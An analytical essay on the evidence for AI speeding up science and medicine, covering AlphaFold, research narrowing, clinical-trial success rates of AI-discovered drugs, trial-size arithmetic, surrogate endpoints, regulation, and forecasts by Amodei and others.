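AlphaFold made part of the work of determining protein structures easier. Researchers usually turn X-ray measurements into a structure by starting from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, they could do this about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative whose structure was known. That gap shrank to less than 10 points once they could start from AlphaFold's predictions. But they still had to make the protein, grow crystals and take them to an X-ray source, so speeding up one computational step did little to speed up the whole process, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

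### From predicted structures to drugs

Hill and Stein also measured what other scientists did with the predictions. Only about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions offered much more new information about the other 92%. After the release, the number of papers on proteins without known structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on proteins with them, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Some of this increase may come from scientists switching from the second group to the first, which would change the direction of research without increasing the amount.

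Some of the new work led to confirmed findings. The laboratory of biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins, one of which had no known role in reproduction, join together and attach to Bouncer. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

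Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in drug research towards the newly predicted proteins in three years. They counted published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein, an early step in finding a drug. The estimates are noisy, and companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein think biologists may first need to use cells and animals to work out what these proteins do in disease. If so, drug research on them may increase later.

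In 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 paper by one of its students that had seemed to offer stronger evidence, reporting large gains from AI in a materials laboratory. The paper's figures therefore can't be used as evidence.

Giving AI to randomly chosen scientists would deal with the problem that keen and productive people adopt it first. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a field experiment of this kind with consultants. Those who had a language model completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, but on a task just beyond the model's ability they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A trial in biology could count confirmed findings instead of tasks, but it would have to run for years.

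### More output on narrower topics

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI helps individual scientists while narrowing science as a whole. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each field, they drew random samples of 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the centre of each sample. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for the papers that used AI, and smaller in all six disciplines, including biology and medicine.

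Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Some overlapped almost entirely, apparently without their authors knowing. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to data availability, since scientists used AI most on topics with plentiful data.

This does not show that whole fields have become narrower. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, and they narrow a field only if they replace work on other subjects. Papers that use similar methods may also look more alike than they are because they share technical vocabulary.

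Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books, as well as newer and less famous papers. AlphaFold moved research towards neglected proteins. The effect may depend on what the AI provides. A tool for analysing data attracts scientists to subjects that already have plenty of it, whereas AlphaFold provided information where there had been none.

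The AI's capability may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theory by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists stay with them, and only much more capable AI leads them to explore unfamiliar ones.

If each scientist produced more papers while the field studied fewer questions, the number of papers would overstate progress. For example, if a field went from 100 papers on 90 questions to 110 papers on 80, it would publish 10% more papers but address 11% fewer questions. Some overlap is useful because it shows which results hold up. But Amodei expects major discoveries to come from possibilities that others have missed, and these would be harder to find if scientists crowded into the same questions. Crowding would also add to the duplicated effort that already reduces the benefit of extra researchers.

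AI researchers would not have to crowd together in this way, because they have no careers to advance with the citations that popular topics bring. Their operators can assign them to neglected topics, as OpenAI and its partners did when they gave each gene in the mouse-brain atlas its own agent. But those agents could study obscure genes only because a laboratory had already switched the genes off and measured the results. Hao and colleagues likewise call for AI that expands what scientists can observe and test as well as what they can analyse.

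## The record in clinical trials, and forecasts about it

Transformer reported in August 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. That was still true on 18 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though the FDA is due to decide on one candidate in March 2027. Part of the reason is that AI-designed drugs have had little time to go through trials. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams said in Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) that the first wave was just entering early trials, so it was "too early to call it".

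### Success rates in phases I and II

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) made the first count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Among molecules from companies built around AI, 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II. The IQVIA Institute's newer count, which Roland summarized in May 2026, covers small companies over the latest three years.

| Group | Phase I success | Phase II success | Sample |
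|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 80–90% | About 40% | 24 in phase I, 10 in phase II |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies (Roland) | 75% | Same as similar companies | "Relatively small" |
| Whole industry, 2014–23 (Citeline) | 47.3% | 28.0% | 10,954 programmes |
| Whole industry (Sertkaya and Berger) | 60.2% | 35.9% | Averages |

With 21 successes out of 24, the true phase I rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, a range above both industry averages. With 4 successes out of 10, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so we can learn almost nothing from the count about whether AI helps there. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from Citeline's 28% would take about 115 completed phase II programmes, while detecting a doubling to 56% would take a little over 20.

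Jayatunga and colleagues think the phase I result means that AI is good at finding molecules that behave like drugs, but there are other possible explanations. A drug usually counts as a phase I success if its developer goes on to phase II, and a small company with one or two drugs has a strong incentive to do so. The IQVIA Institute compared small companies with other small companies, which removes much of this problem. It also confirmed that each programme had used AI, which is why its sample is small. But most of those programmes aimed at known targets, and a target that other companies have already blocked safely in people carries less risk.

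If AI really does raise the phase I success rate from 47.3% to 75% and changes nothing else, the share of drugs entering phase I that reach the market would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%, by Citeline's figures. That would be useful, but companies would still run about seven phase II programmes for each approved drug, and the later phases need most of the patients.

Some drug candidates have also failed outright. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. Schrödinger, a company that designs molecules by computer, stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, IntuitionLabs reports. Even researchers at Insilico Medicine, which sells AI drug discovery, wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase II about as often as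 other drugs.

### Choosing the target

A well-designed molecule will still fail in phase II if its target doesn't drive the disease. According to Roland, most of the programmes in the IQVIA Institute's count used AI to design a molecule, and fewer used it to find the target. An improvement in phase I and none in phase II is about what one would expect from that.

Choosing better drug targets seems to help a lot. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues found that drugs with human genetic evidence linking their target to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to launch as those without it. The figure rose to 3.7 times when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by single genes. The advantage was largest in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works.

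This is a correlation, and some diseases with clear genetics may be easier to treat for other reasons. But the size of the effect matters for AI, because searching genetic data for targets mostly requires thinking. If a company raised the share of its candidates with genetic support from 10% to 50%, and those candidates remained 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others, its overall success rate would rise by about 55%. Most of its drugs would still fail, because even supported drugs would succeed only 26% of the time if unsupported ones succeeded 10% of the time.

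Companies have been able to look up this evidence for years without AI. AI researchers could contribute by finding targets that the usual genetic searches miss, but only one drug in late trials tests that directly.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Three drugs with some claim to the AI label had reached phase III or beyond by November:

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
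| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA review | Decision due mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two phase III trials, each planned for 786 people | Results in late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase III, about 320 patients in China | Results in October 2029 |

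In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, completely clearing the skin of 35% of patients compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda reported serious medical problems in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, compared with under 1% on placebo, but said it had found no new safety concern.

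Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on whose definition is used. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't record whether developers used AI. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Transformer objects to a similar claim about Moderna's cancer vaccine, whose developers used ordinary machine learning and began testing it in people before ChatGPT existed.

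AI has already succeeded under a looser definition that counts helping to find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved it for this use in hospital patients in 2022.

Rentosertib has the best claim to being called an AI-discovered drug. Insilico's scientists write in *AI Meets IPF* that it is the first drug to show promise in a phase IIa trial (a small, early phase II trial) after AI had found both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. In the 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

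The trial was too small to be conclusive. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the result for the highest dose was about as uncertain, the interval for the difference between the groups would run from roughly −17 to 254 millilitres, which just includes zero. The data on patients' quality of life were also largely inconclusive.

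Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico nevertheless skipped the larger phase II trial that would normally follow, at least in China. The first phase III patient took the drug in September 2026. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI lets the company go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

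### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Amodei thinks clinical trials would move faster if the drugs were better, since an obvious benefit takes fewer patients to prove. He says bureaucracy slows trials down, but a lot of the delay comes from having to measure carefully the effects of drugs that barely work.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Let *d* be the average difference between treated and untreated patients, divided by the standard deviation (how much patients vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

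*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real effect. Because *d* is squared, a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. Each trial in the table below has two equal groups and recruits 50 people a month.

| Effect (*d*) | Patients per group | Time to recruit | Total if the outcome takes 1 year | Total if the outcome takes 5 years |
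|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 16 months | 28 months | 76 months |
| 0.4 | 100 | 4 months | 16 months | 64 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 month | 13 months | 61 months |

Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 saves a year in both cases, which is a large part of the total if the outcome takes one year but makes little difference if it takes five.

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, gave roughly this reply in 2026. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei had speculated that, as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials might take one year. Teslo answers in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A good drug is more likely to pass, but somebody still has to recruit the patients, ship the drug, satisfy the regulator and wait for the outcome.

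Her main example is osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, against 57.8% across all diseases. For this disease, drug developers already have something like the good predictions that AI is supposed to bring. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because trials have to show fewer broken bones and most people don't break a bone in any given year. A trial therefore typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

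The example is a good one, though I would not take it quite as far as Teslo does.

A trial of this kind ends when enough fractures have happened, and it needs fewer if the drug is more effective. The number needed is about 31 / (ln *h*)², where *h* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial needs about 247 fractures to show the benefit of a drug that prevents 30% of them, but only about 65 if the drug prevents half. With 10,000 people and a 1% yearly fracture rate in the untreated group, the more effective drug would shorten the wait from 2.9 years to about 10 months. Real trials would save less, because a drug takes time to strengthen bone and regulators want to know that the benefit lasts.

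Safety also sets a minimum trial size. If none of 100 treated patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 3% of people. Ruling out a side effect that affects more than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients. This can be far more than are needed to show that a drug works. With 70% of patients responding to zasocitinib and 12% to placebo, roughly ten people per group would have been enough to show that it works, but Takeda's phase III results cover nearly 3,000. Regulators accept much less evidence of safety for a deadly cancer with no other treatment than for a skin condition that people may treat for decades.

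Rentosertib's phase III trial should take about 37 months from the first patient to the main results, and each patient spends 12 of those months in treatment. If recruitment takes up all of the other 25 months, a trial of a drug with twice the effect could finish in about 18 months, because it would need only a quarter of the patients. That is half the time, but still longer than the year Amodei suggested, and it leaves out phases I and II and the regulator's review.

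### Why the Covid-19 vaccines were fast

Amodei's best example of fast clinical trials comes from the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. Moderna took about that long to get from its first volunteer, in March 2020, to emergency authorization in December, but full approval took longer.

The vaccines had a very large effect. In Pfizer and BioNTech's phase III trial, 162 people on placebo caught Covid-19 and only 8 on the vaccine did. But the trial was not small. It enrolled more than 43,000 people, because even in a pandemic fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill during the few months that it took. Several other conditions made it quick:

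- The virus was everywhere, so cases built up within months. Ten times fewer infections would have meant waiting about ten times as long.
- The outcome came soon, since people who catch the virus fall ill within days or weeks.
- Scientists already knew which protein to aim at, and how to hold it in the right shape, from work on earlier coronaviruses.
- Governments paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.
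- Volunteers were plentiful, companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

AI could help choose the protein and design the vaccine. Money and political urgency could speed up recruitment, manufacturing and review for other diseases too, but Alzheimer's would still develop too slowly for a trial to produce results in weeks. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months, but the large trials needed more than three months to collect their first results. Approval in two months would have required other evidence, such as results from deliberately infecting volunteers.

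### Surrogate endpoints

If the outcome patients care about is slow to appear, a trial can instead measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner and stands in for that outcome. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour size for how long patients live. Both Amodei and Teslo want more surrogate endpoints.

Surrogate endpoints can change which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which the economists Budish, Roin and Williams examined private spending on cancer research. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

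Relying on a bad surrogate measure can kill people. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. When researchers tested the drugs in a controlled trial in the late 1980s, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but the patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of the control group.

Researchers have to check that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, not just that sick people have more of it. They usually do this by collecting many trials that measured both and seeing whether the drugs that moved the surrogate most also helped patients most. Transformer describes a circular problem, in which AI could find and validate surrogates that make trials faster, but only with data from trials that run at today's speed.

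This problem is more serious for some diseases than others. Decades of osteoporosis trials have measured both bone density and fractures, so much of the waiting is already over. The effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate still took 12 years, Teslo writes, because different companies held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the FDA's process was slow and opaque. AI researchers could have merged the datasets quickly once they had them. There are few successful Alzheimer's drugs to learn from, and almost no trials on ageing have measured how long people lived.

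Amodei guesses that the most important thing for extending lifespan may be a reliable marker of ageing that is "non-Goodhart-able". The term comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. This would be a particular problem with millions of AI researchers, who could search a huge number of compounds for those that improve a marker in the blood. Many of the compounds that score best might not slow ageing.

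A more modest use of AI is to measure changes in medical scans. Brainomix (2026), which sells software that reads lung scans, reports that its measurements detected effects of a different lung-fibrosis drug in a phase IIa trial. If scans can show a change in scarring before patients notice one, developers could drop weak drugs sooner. It would take more time to prove that patients with such a change on their scans live longer as a result.

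### Running and regulating trials

AI can already help to run trials, at least at the margins. Teslo's examples are drafting documents for regulators, choosing hospitals, matching patients to trials and handling data. Choosing hospitals well could be important, because recruitment is slow and some sites find few or no patients. Even so, the IQVIA Institute found that the industry's development times rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, while its overall success rate did not change.

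In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, so that regulators can use the predictions as soon as they are good enough. His list includes predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing doses, and "synthetic control arms", in which records of past patients replace some of the people on placebo. If a trial of 320 patients were split equally between drug and placebo, replacing half of the placebo group would mean the trial needed 80 fewer patients. But past patients may have been sicker or had worse care, which would make the drug look better than it is.

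Teslo wants more early trials in people, and wants them to start sooner. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them and the developer notifies the regulator, while American developers must first apply to the FDA. Industry leaders told her that the Australian process gets trials started about twice as fast. She thinks early human data matter for AI too, because most models are trained on data from cells and animals and won't predict the results of human trials with near-certainty until they have much more data from people.

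The two proposals can go together. Amodei's depends on AI predictions becoming good enough to replace some evidence, but regulators could adopt Teslo's whether or not that happens. The politics may also be slow. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders had made it uncertain how fast the agency would proceed with its own AI plans.

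### Forecasts that can be scored

Most predictions about AI and medicine have no date or no clear test. These come closest to having both:

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib could win approval 3 to 4 years after phase III begins, if all goes well | A lead investigator, 2026 | September 2029 to September 2030 |
| AI tools could cut the time to market from about 12 years to 7 or 8 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, 2026 | 2033 or later |
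| Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be relics in under a decade | Amodei, November 2026 | 2036 |
| AI will not cure most diseases in the next 10 years | Ray Dogum, a trade editor, November 2026 | 2036 |
| Trials will take about one year | Amodei, 2026 | No date |

EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* reports Narasimhan's forecast, which would mean saving four or five years. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, all the work before human trials takes about two and a half years. Even if AI reduced that to zero, trials or reviews would still have to get at least a year and a half shorter. If recruitment and the gaps between trials are still getting longer in 2028, that will be an early sign that the forecast is probably wrong.

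Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about AI drug discovery, but says of curing most diseases in ten years, "it's just not going to happen". His disagreement with Amodei will be easy to judge only if the outcome is extreme. If cancer deaths instead fell by half by 2036, both could claim to have been partly right.

In the posts that prompted Transformer's August article, Amodei wrote that the promise of an AI cure for cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people consider it deceptive. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Three months later, Anthropic was selling its shares with the video that predicted the end of those diseases in less than a decade.

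The FDA's decision on zasocitinib will come first, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI can find new biology, since the target was already known and a competitor's drug against it was already on sale. The press will probably treat the decision as a verdict on AI anyway. Rentosertib's results in 2029 will be a better test. If the patients are split evenly between groups, the trial should detect an effect about half as large as the one in phase IIa, so a clear failure would count against TNIK as a target. A success would show that AI can pick a target that works in patients, but not how often it can do so.
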